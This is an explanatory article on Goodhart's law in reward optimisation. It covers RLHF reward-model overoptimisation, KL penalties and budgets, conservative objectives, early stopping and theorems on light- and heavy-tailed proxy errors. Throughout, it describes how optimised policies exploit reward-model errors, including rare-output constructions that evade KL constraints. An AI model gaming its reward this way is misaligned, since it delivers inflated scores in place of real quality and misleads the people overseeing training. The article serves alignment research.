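# Staying close to the data as a remedy for Goodhart's law: KL penalties, conservative objective models and early stopping

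## Proxies, reference distributions and three ways to stay close to the data

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a paper on monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists that paper as the first reference to the law. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that in 1970 Goodhart and Crockett had found a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money and later movements in output and prices. The relationship no longer held once policymakers used it. Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical pattern will usually break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes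 from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

In machine learning, the measure is usually a score that a computer can calculate, and the pressure comes from an optimiser, which is any training procedure or search that changes a system's outputs to raise the score. One family of remedies keeps using the imperfect score but holds the outputs close to the kind on which people fitted and checked the score.

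### The proxy and its error

Call the thing the designer wants the true value, V. It is usually impossible to measure while the optimiser runs, so the optimiser works on a proxy, U. The error X is whatever separates them:

U = V + X

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces the subject with the example of school exams. V is a student's knowledge, U is the mark, and X is everything else that affects the mark, such as luck with the questions. Among students who simply study, marks track knowledge quite well. If the result matters enough, some students will cheat, and their marks then rise only because X does.

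The language-model case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a network that assigns each response a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts which response a person will choose. Finally they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Here U is the reward model's score and V is how good the response really is. (Since the fit depends only on differences, the zero point of U is arbitrary. Writing U = V + X assumes that someone has put both on a common scale.)

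*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of how a reward model can go wrong. Suppose that longer answers are always better among the responses people compared. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. At some length beyond any in its data, extra words stop helping, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments at OpenAI, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

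Staying close to the data might help because developers can roughly estimate the size of X on responses like those in the comparisons. They do this by holding back some comparisons and checking how often the reward model predicts them correctly. On other responses, X depends on how the fitted function extrapolates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a policy towards responses that the comparisons barely cover. The errors found there are a biased sample, because picking outputs for a high V + X favours a high X as well as a high V, and so selects overestimates over underestimates.

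A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three possible outputs. The system produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy U mixes true value with a spurious feature that is strong in the third output, and it scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the system's ordinary output, the proxy correlates strongly with true value, at about 0.88, but it gives its top score to the rare third output, which is the worst of the three. An optimiser that maximises U will produce only the third output, and average true value will fall from 0.74 to 0.40.

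### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high U also selects for the noise in U, so V turns out lower than U suggests.
- **Extremal:** selection moves outcomes into a region where the old relationship between U and V no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
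- **Adversarial:** another agent, with different goals, exploits the fact that someone is selecting on U.

Staying close to the data mainly addresses the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that typical outputs avoid the problem and that optimising too hard leads away from them. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to account for most of the decline in true reward they measured.

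Regressional error, by contrast, is present in the reference data too, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also comparatively mild. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a formula in Gao and colleagues' paper implies that half of every gain in U is a real gain in V, so more optimisation never makes things worse.

Staying close to the data helps less with the other two. It may keep an intervention small, but it will not fix a proxy that someone can manipulate through behaviour that looks ordinary. For example, a student who cheats discreetly hands in an exam script that looks normal.

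### Measuring distance from the reference

A policy assigns a probability to each possible output, which for a language model means each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy is the one the optimiser has to stay near. In RLHF, this is normally the language model before reinforcement learning.

For any single output, the density ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. A ratio of 5 means that the output has become five times likelier. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, with the average taken over what the new policy produces. If P is the new policy and Q the reference,

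KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The unit of KL is the nat when the logarithms are natural. KL is zero when the two policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy can produce an output that the reference never would.

If a reference policy gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and training makes the two equally likely, the density ratios are 0.56 for short answers and 5 for long ones. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × log 0.56 + 0.5 × log 5, or about 0.51 nats.

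Suppose instead that training raises the probability of one peculiar answer from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The density ratio for that answer is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than a sixth of the previous figure. KL takes the logarithm of the ratio and weights it by how often the output occurs, so even a very large change in the probability of a rare output can add little to the total. Much of the theoretical case against KL constraints is based on this property.

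Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the KL divergences at each token add up over a response. An average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens. Readers therefore need to know whether a KL figure is per token or per response to interpret it.

There are two ways to use KL as a restraint. A KL penalty subtracts a cost from the proxy, so that the optimiser maximises

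E[U] − β · KL(P‖Q)

where E[U] is the average proxy score under the new policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A KL budget sets a fixed ceiling: maximise E[U], subject to KL(P‖Q) ≤ d. In practice the two overlap. Developers often adjust β during training to hold KL near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, note, and the penalty then works much like a budget.

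The three-output example shows what a penalty can do. The optimal policy for each β follows from exponential tilting, which reweights the reference by the exponential of U/β. Applied to the numbers above, it gives:

| Penalty strength β | KL from reference (nats) | Share of the rare, bad output | Average proxy U | Average true value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no optimisation | 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
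| 0.05 | 0.47 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 3.91 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The proxy U improves on every line. True value V improves at first, while the optimiser is mostly moving probability from the second output to the first, then falls as the optimiser shifts probability to the third. Overoptimisation is the stage at which U still rises but V falls. A well-chosen β avoids most of it here and gives a higher true value than both the reference and the unrestrained optimum. But we can't tell from the U column where to stop. Between β = 0.05 and β = 0.005, U rises by 0.02 while V drops by about 0.3.

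Another way to optimise a proxy involves no training at all. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest U. Its distance from the reference has a simple formula, which Gao and colleagues use throughout their experiments:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The best of 16 samples is 1.8 nats from the reference in KL divergence, the best of 1,000 is 5.9, and the best of 60,000 is about 10. Best-of-N can also make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the reference, because an output must be among the N draws to be selected. A KL budget does not guarantee such a limit for individual outputs.

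### Light and heavy tails

How much damage a rare output can do depends on how large the error on it can be. This depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly extreme values of X become rare.

Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, under which a variable X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. This means that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If it shrinks at least exponentially fast, the variable is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while power laws, in which the probability of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x, are heavy-tailed.

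Large errors are far rarer under a normal distribution than under a power law. Suppose the typical size of an error is its median absolute value. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance of an error more than ten times the typical size is about one in 65 billion. For a power law in which the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x^3, it is one in 2,000. At twenty times the typical size, the chance is less than one in 10^40 for the normal distribution and one in 16,000 for the power law. In practice, random sampling would never produce an error that large under the normal distribution, but a few days of ordinary chatbot use could produce one under the power law.

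When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. If the error X is heavy-tailed and V is not, an extremely high score is therefore mostly evidence of a very large error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the severity of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

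### Three remedies

The KL penalty constrains the policy and leaves the proxy unchanged. The reward model may still give some responses absurdly high scores, but the policy incurs a penalty if it moves away from the reference policy to reach them. Kwa and colleagues describe the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward model by keeping the policy near the distribution on which that model was trained. This works as intended only if the reference policy matches the training data. The two match in the set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, where the model that generates the responses for comparison is also the starting point for reinforcement learning. If developers instead reuse a reward model fitted to another system's responses, a small KL divergence is much weaker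 evidence that its scores are reliable.

A conservative objective model changes the proxy. It is usually used in offline optimisation, where an engineer has measurements of, say, a few thousand existing designs and must propose a better one without measuring anything new. A model fitted ordinarily to those measurements will overrate some designs unlike any in the data, and a search for the highest score will find them. Conservative training adds a term that lowers the scores of the unfamiliar designs the search would reach. The search can then use the altered score with no separate penalty for distance. If the altered score never exceeds V for any design the search reaches, a design with a high score is good. The drawback is that this training may also lower the score of a design that is both novel and excellent.

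*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same pessimism to policies. It replaces the raw proxy with a lower bound on the trained policy's true improvement over the reference policy. The bound depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward and on the distance between the two policies. If the assumed correlation is right, raising the bound above zero would guarantee a real improvement.

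Early stopping limits the search without changing the proxy or the set of allowed policies. Training starts at the reference policy and moves away from it, so stopping sooner generally keeps the policy closer to the reference. Choosing a small N in best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, its effect on the true score was much like that of stopping earlier. It is hard to know when to stop because nobody can measure the true score to see when it begins to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids this fall in decision problems with finitely many states and actions.

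All three methods share a drawback, which is that the best outputs may be far from the data. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind produces catastrophe, and show that limiting its capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and yields something valuable. This result depends heavily on getting the amount right. They also point out that judging by outcomes is attractive because a system might find ways to do things that no human knows how to do. Records of past human behaviour will contain few of those methods.

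In the three-output example, a moderate penalty was enough to limit the exploitation of the proxy's errors because the policy could favor a good output without moving far from the reference distribution, and the error on the bad output was small. If the rare output had scored 1,000 instead of 0.64, it would have dominated at every value of β in the table.

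## What theory guarantees for a KL budget when errors are light-tailed

A KL budget can limit how far the true value V falls, given only a condition on V's own tails. Guaranteeing that V rises also depends on how the error X relates to V, so light tails alone are not enough.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The optimal policies in the three-output example came from exponential tilting. Written out in full, with E_P and E_Q for averages under a policy P and the reference policy Q, the tilted policy is

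P*(x) = Q(x) · e^(U(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^(U/β)]

To see why P* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for U, which gives U(x) = β log(P*(x)/Q(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the penalised objective gives, for any policy P,

E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖Q) = β log Z − β · KL(P‖P*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when P equals P* and negative otherwise. So P* is the only optimum if Z is finite.

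The same policies also maximise average U under a fixed KL budget. If P* lies exactly d nats from the reference, no other policy within d nats can have a higher average U, because it would then score higher than P* on the penalised objective. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this equivalence to find the highest average reward at every budget by varying β.

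Real training only approximates P*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that drawing even one token from it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text. The approximation matters less for the limits on harm below, which hold for any policy, than for the results about gains, most of which describe the exact optimum.

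### How far K nats can move an average

The identity above also yields a general inequality. Set β = 1 and replace U by any function f of the output. Since KL(P‖P*) is never negative,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f]

Now let Y be any quantity that depends on the output, such as its true value or its length, and write K for KL(P‖Q). Choosing f = λ(Y − E_Q[Y]) for some positive λ and dividing by λ gives

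E_P[Y] − E_Q[Y] ≤ K/λ + (1/λ) · log E_Q[e^(λ(Y − E_Q[Y]))]

The last term depends on the tails of Y under the reference. Y is sub-Gaussian with scale s if the logarithm in that term is at most λ²s²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. Roughly, this means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If Y is normal, s can be its standard deviation, and if Y is confined to an interval, s can be half the interval's width.

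For a sub-Gaussian Y, the right-hand side is at most K/λ + λs²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). The same argument applied to −Y limits movement in the other direction, so

|E_P[Y] − E_Q[Y]| ≤ s · √(2K)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this bound holds for every policy at a finite KL divergence from the reference, so no training algorithm can exceed it. Doubling the largest possible shift requires four times the KL divergence.

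Best-of-16 sampling illustrates the bound. If proxy scores under the reference are normal with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is log 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, so the average score can rise by at most √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92. The highest of 16 draws averages 1.77, slightly below the bound, because best-of-16 is not the tilted policy. Tilting a normal variable with standard deviation s meets the bound exactly, since it moves the mean by s²/β, leaves the spread unchanged and has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats.

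The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N gives only an upper limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable. If no output has a probability above one in a million, it is off by less than 0.001 nats for best-of-16. Overestimating K leaves the bound valid but makes it looser.

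Some light-tailed distributions, such as the exponential, have a heavier upper tail than any normal distribution and so are not sub-Gaussian. For these, Mroueh proves a bound of s√(2K) + cK, where c, in the extra term, measures how slowly the tail decays. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, then s = c = 1, and the bound for best-of-16 is 3.75, compared with an actual gain of 2.38.

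Kwa and colleagues prove the most general version. If a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, any limit on KL also limits its mean, and the mean returns to its reference value as KL goes to zero, though the result gives no rate. This follows from the inequality with λ, because light tails make the last term finite for at least some positive λ.

### A limit on harm

If the true value V is sub-Gaussian under the reference with scale s, a budget of K nats cannot lower its average by more than s√(2K). This limit holds for any error X, even one that is heavy-tailed or chosen by an adversary. Heavy-tailed errors allow the average of U to grow enormously with almost no KL, but the same small KL keeps the average of V close to its reference value.

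This guarantee weakens as the budget grows. V can fall by at most 0.45 times its scale at 0.1 nats, and by up to 4.5 times its scale at 10 nats. If V is normal, a fall of 4.5 times its scale would make the average response about as bad as the worst in 250,000 from the reference policy. If true values lie between 0 and 1, the scale is at most 1/2, and the limit rules nothing out once K reaches 2 nats, because V cannot fall by more than 1 anyway.

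The scale s can also be far larger than the standard deviation. Suppose one output in a million is a disaster with a true value of −1,000, and every other output has a true value of 0. The standard deviation of V is then 1. A budget of 0.08 nats is enough to raise the disaster's probability to one in a hundred, which lowers average V by 10. Using the standard deviation as s would put the limit on that drop at only 0.4. The smallest s that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition here is about 190, which puts the limit at 77. The guarantee is still correct, but to use it developers would have to know how bad the rarest outputs are, and they would not learn that from an ordinary sample of outputs.

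The bound limits gains in V as well as losses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a second ceiling that comes from the preference data. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, people have compared M pairs of responses, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. The gain in true reward is then at most

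σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so a budget above 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats rewards as independent. Comparisons therefore give no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model is meant to generalise to them.

### When the error is independent of the true value

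Optimising U is worthwhile only if V rises, so a limit on how far V can fall is not enough to justify it. The simplest case in which V rises is when V and X are independent under the reference policy.

Tilting weights each output by e^((V+X)/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, their joint distribution is also a product, so tilting by U tilts V and X separately and leaves them independent. V then has the same distribution as if the designer had optimised V directly with the same β. The average of V never falls as the penalty weakens, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of V under the tilted policy.

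The error still uses up part of the KL budget. Suppose V and the error X are both normal with variance 1. Tilting raises each mean by 1/β, and each shift uses 1/(2β²) nats, for a total of 1/β². With a budget of 4 nats, 1/β is 2, so V rises by 2 and the proxy U by 4. Optimising V directly would have raised it by 2.83 with the same budget. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, V rises by only 0.89 while U rises by 8.9. V still improves, but most of the budget goes to raising the error.

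Kwa and colleagues generalise this in their Theorem 4. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then the average of V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. (The formal statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion makes clear that the theorem relies on it.)

The theorem needs a stronger condition on the tails than "light-tailed" suggests. Let V be normal with variance 1 and let X be exponential with mean 1. Raising the mean of X from 1 to m takes m − 1 − log m nats of KL divergence, so for large m each further unit of error adds about one nat. If β is below 1, the penalty for that nat is smaller than the one-unit gain in U. The penalised score then has no maximum, Z is infinite, and the optimal policy that the theorem describes does not exist.

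In this example a fixed budget still has an optimum, but V gains little from it. The optimal policy is a tilted one with β above 1, and it raises V by 1/β, which stays below 1 however large the budget. With 4 nats, V rises by 0.85 and U by 6.4. With 10 nats, V rises by 0.92 and U by 13. A larger budget never lowers the true value, but nearly all of the extra gain in U is error. V can grow without limit only if the tail of X is thinner than every exponential, as the normal distribution's is.

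Their Theorem 6 includes such a condition. It uses a different model of optimisation, in which a policy draws from the reference and keeps only outputs with U above a threshold t. The theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, which rules out the exponential distribution for X. Under these assumptions, the average V of the kept outputs goes to infinity as t grows.

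The proof compares outputs whose V is below some level c with those whose V is above c + 1. For U to exceed t, an output in the lower group needs an error at least one unit larger than an output in the upper group does. When t is high, the larger error is far less likely, so almost none of the outputs with U above t come from the lower group. This holds for any c, so the average of V grows without bound as t increases.

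Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N with independent V and X, where V had twice the standard deviation of X and N ranged from 1 to 65,536. When the error was normally distributed, V rose steadily with N.

### When the error depends on the true value

The assumption that errors are independent of true quality is hard to defend for a learned reward model. If the model overrates long answers and people dislike very long answers, large errors will occur mostly on poor responses.

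An exact formula for the change in V is available without independence. Write w for the density ratio P*(x)/Q(x), whose average under the reference is 1. Then E_P*[V] = E_Q[V · w], and therefore

E_P*[V] − E_Q[V] = Cov_Q(V, w), where w = e^(U/β)/Z

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for any pair of rewards, one for training and one for evaluation. When the penalty is strong, w is nearly linear in U, and V changes by about Cov_Q(V, U)/β. The first steps of optimisation therefore raise the true value whenever it is positively correlated with the proxy on ordinary outputs. As the penalty weakens, w puts more weight on the outputs with the highest proxy scores, so the change in V depends increasingly on the true value of those outputs.

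With normal variables the top scores hold no surprises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let V and X be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. As the threshold m grows,

E[V | U > m] ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The numerator is the covariance of V and U under the reference, and the denominator is the variance of U. The sign of a + c therefore determines whether V rises or falls at every strength of optimisation. The same holds for tilting, which moves V by (a + c)/β.

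For example, let V have variance 1, X variance 4, and their covariance be −1.5. U then has variance 2, as it did when V and X were independent with variance 1 each. With 4 nats, U again rises by 4, but V falls by 1 instead of rising by 2. A developer who saw only the proxy scores and the KL divergence could not tell the two cases apart. But V and U are negatively correlated on ordinary outputs, so a check on held-out comparisons beforehand should reveal the problem. The paper's main text rules this case out by assuming that V has a larger variance than X, but the version in the appendix drops that assumption.

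Majka and El-Mhamdi also propose names for the possible outcomes of strong optimisation. Under benign Goodhart, V reaches its maximum even though its correlation with U among the selected outputs goes to zero. Under weak Goodhart, average V stays below some level short of its maximum, and under strong Goodhart it goes to its minimum. (This is harsher than the earlier use of "strong" by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, for whom it meant only that over-optimising does harm.)

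The normal case with positive a + c is benign. If V and X are independent with variance 1, the correlation between V and U is 0.71 over all outputs but only 0.27 among those with U above 4. Those outputs still have an average V of 2.2. So selecting on a proxy may still find outputs with high V, even when the proxy no longer ranks the top outputs well.

Outside the normal case, a proxy can pass a check on ordinary outputs and still give poor results on V. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V, and all the tails are light.

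When a policy keeps only outputs with U above a high threshold t, an output without error needs V > t, which has probability roughly e^(−t²/2). An output in the noisy band, with V = v, needs an error above t − v, which has a far larger probability of roughly e^(−(t−v)²/8). Almost every output kept therefore comes from the band, so V cannot grow past 1. Within the band, expanding the square produces a factor of e^(tv/4), which gives more weight to values of v near the upper edge as t grows. Average V is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.89 at t = 40, and its limit is 1. The footnote overlooks this factor and gives the limit as 0, but it is right that V stays bounded, whereas with independent normal errors V would grow without limit.

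In that example, optimisation still leaves V higher than it started. This is no longer true if we move the noisy band to poor outputs, with V between −3 and −1. The proxy is still unbiased at every level of V, and its correlation with V on ordinary outputs rises from 0.52 to 0.78. The optimal policies under a KL penalty now behave as follows, with both averages starting at zero.

| Penalty strength β | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy U | Average true value V |
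|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 7.95 | 5.78 | −0.63 |
| 0.4 | 14.35 | 8.65 | −1.19 |

V peaks at about 0.72, near 1.1 nats, and returns to its starting value by 4.7 nats. This is overoptimisation, even though the proxy is unbiased and light-tailed and agrees well with the true value on ordinary data. Light tails did not produce a gain, but they limited the damage, since the general bound would have allowed V to fall by 5.4 at 14 nats.

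Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns for V under optimisation against an imperfect proxy: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. Their theorem that a bounded true reward can change direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger does not hold in general. In the original footnote example, the average V at each proxy score is bounded, yet as the KL penalty weakens, V rises to 0.46, falls to 0.43 and then rises towards 1. A developer who could measure V and stopped at the first decline would usually do well, but would not always find the best policy.

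The change-of-measure bound, applied to the error X, can guarantee a real gain without any assumption about how X and V depend on each other. If X is sub-Gaussian under the reference with scale s, a KL divergence of K nats can raise its average by at most s√(2K). Any rise in U beyond that amount must be a gain in V. Suppose U rises by 4 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. With an error of scale 1, at most 2.83 of the rise can be error, so V has gained at least 1.17. With an error of scale 2, as in the negatively correlated normal example, the whole rise could be error, so the bound doesn't guarantee any gain in V. Mroueh uses a related argument for best-of-N: if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε, the true gain is within 2ε of the proxy gain. In practice, s and ε are hard to find because both depend on the largest errors, while held-out comparisons measure typical ones.

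Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and V causes overoptimisation in practice. The reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors should not make V fall, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen it fall. Kwa and colleagues propose that a policy trained towards high error activates features of the reward model that are bad by the true standard, much as the noisy band draws the optimiser towards poor outputs. They leave open the possibility that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they examined.

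## Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL budget in theory

If the error X is heavy-tailed, no KL budget, however small, limits the average proxy score U. Kwa and colleagues prove this by constructing policies that behave like the reference policy almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous error. These policies can make the average U arbitrarily high while barely changing the true value V.

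### How a rare error gets past the penalty

Theorem 1 starts from any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, which we can set to zero. Given a number c and a threshold t greater than c, we build a new distribution in which the outcomes above t have a total probability of c/t. We keep their relative probabilities the same and scale down all other probabilities by a common factor to make room.

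Every outcome above t is worth more than t, so together these outcomes add more than (c/t) · t = c to the mean. The outcomes below t lose little probability and contribute about as much as before, so the mean rises by about c or more.

The KL divergence is easy to calculate because the density ratio takes only two values, one on each side of t. If q is the probability of exceeding t under the reference,

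KL = (c/t) · log((c/t)/q) + (1 − c/t) · log((1 − c/t)/(1 − q))

The second term is close to zero for large t, and the first is at most (c/t) · log(1/q). By definition, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t for a heavy tail, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. This holds for any c, so for any target M and any budget ε, some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε.

As an example, suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is t^−3, for t of at least 1. The mean error is then 1.5, and errors above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, the construction gives:

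| Threshold t | Probability above t under the reference | Probability above t under the new policy | KL (nats) | Rise in mean error | Largest possible rise for a sub-Gaussian error of scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.024 |

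The last column is the bound s√(2K) from the previous section. With a light-tailed error, a smaller budget means a smaller possible gain. Here the gain stays at 15 while the KL divergence falls by a factor of more than 3,000. If the new probability shrinks more slowly than 1/t, for instance as 1/t^0.8, the mean grows without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero.

The tail of the error distribution determines how much the mean error can rise per nat of KL. Raising the probability of an error of size t from q to p adds about p · t to the mean and about p · log(p/q) nats to the KL, so the mean rises by very roughly t/log(1/q) per nat. For a normal distribution with variance 1, log(1/q) is about t²/2, so the gain per nat shrinks as errors get larger. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, log(1/q) equals t, and the gain settles at about one unit of error per nat. For the power law,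 log(1/q) is only 3 log t, so the gain per nat keeps growing as errors get larger.

A KL budget can fail even when the error's tail is much lighter than a power law. Suppose the probability of an error above x is e^(−√x) under the reference policy, so an error above a million has probability e^(−1000). A policy that raises this probability to 0.001% adds 10 to the mean error, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference.

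A KL penalty works no better than a KL budget. Even at β = 100, which is very strong, the policy in the table's last row gains 15 in reward and loses only 0.03 to the penalty. For any β and any policy, another policy scores higher, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 is about a distribution of scores, but a language model chooses tokens. Theorem 3 shows that some token-by-token policy produces the distribution the construction needs. The theorem relies on two properties of RLHF: each token extends the text with no outside randomness, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

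The proof multiplies the probability of each complete response by one factor if its score is above t and by another if it is not. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of responses equals the KL divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. The policy gives each next token its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution, given the partial response so far. The per-token divergences add up to the total for the response, so they are small too.

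A robot or a trading agent lacks the first property. It can choose its actions but not how the world responds, so it may be unable to make a lucky outcome more likely.

Corollary 1 combines this with the limit on V for light-tailed true values. As the KL divergence goes to zero, average U can go to infinity while average V returns to its reference level. If V is sub-Gaussian with scale 1, the last column of the table also gives the most that average V can move in either direction. In the bottom row, average U has risen by 15 and average V has changed by at most 0.024. The corollary doesn't require X and V to be independent.

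Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" means that all the optimisation was wasted, since V ends no better than under the reference. It does not mean that V ends far below that level. The policy in the bottom row would behave like the reference model 99,999 times in 100,000.

Average V can fall a long way if V has a heavy lower tail, because Theorem 1 then applies to −V. If the probability of a true value below −t is t^−3, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats can lower average V by 15 or by any larger amount. Optimising U would favour such a policy only if the outputs with very low V also score well on U. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a measure with no extreme values can still have an extreme error, because X = U − V is very large when V is disastrously low and U is not. The severity of the outcome may then depend more on the true goal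 than on the measure.

### Selecting outputs with a high score

The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5 uses the threshold model from the previous section, which keeps only outputs with U above t. Suppose that X and V are independent, V has a finite mean, X is subexponential, and V's tail is lighter than X's by somewhat more than a factor of t. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single draw does. Then, as t goes to infinity, the average V of the kept outputs returns to its reference value.

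The condition on X means that a large sum almost always has one large part. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, calls this the principle of a single big jump. Under the t^−3 power law, one error above 1,000 is about 16 million times as likely as two independent errors that both exceed 500. Under a normal distribution with variance 1, by contrast, two independent values above 5 are about ten billion times as likely as one above 10. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses this contrast to explain why a normal error does limited harm. With a normal error, a very high score most likely comes from V and X both being high, so V increases too.

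The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges and shows that only one matters, where V is of ordinary size and X supplies nearly the whole score. To score above 1,000, an output with V = 3 needs an error above 997, while an output with V = 0 needs one above 1,000. Under the power law, the first is only 0.9% more likely than the second, so selection barely favours the better output. Outputs in the other three ranges, where V is very low, V and X are both fairly large, or V reaches the threshold with almost no help from X, are too rare to affect the average.

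Mild selection still helps. If V is normal with variance 1 and X follows the power law, the average V is 1.3 among outputs that score above 3, 0.8 above 5, 0.3 above 10 and 0.003 above 1,000.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when V is uniform between 0 and 1. V levels off if the error is exponential, but if the error follows a power law, V rises, drops sharply and ends at its unoptimised average. They also explain why a higher U can go with a lower V among the top outputs. Under a power law, the expected overshoot is proportional to the error needed to reach the threshold. With the t^−3 tail and a threshold of 10, outputs with V = 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that reach the threshold have an average error of 15, which is also their average score. Outputs with V = 1 need an error of at least 9, and those that reach the threshold have an average error of 13.5, so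 their average score is 14.5, lower than that of the worse outputs.

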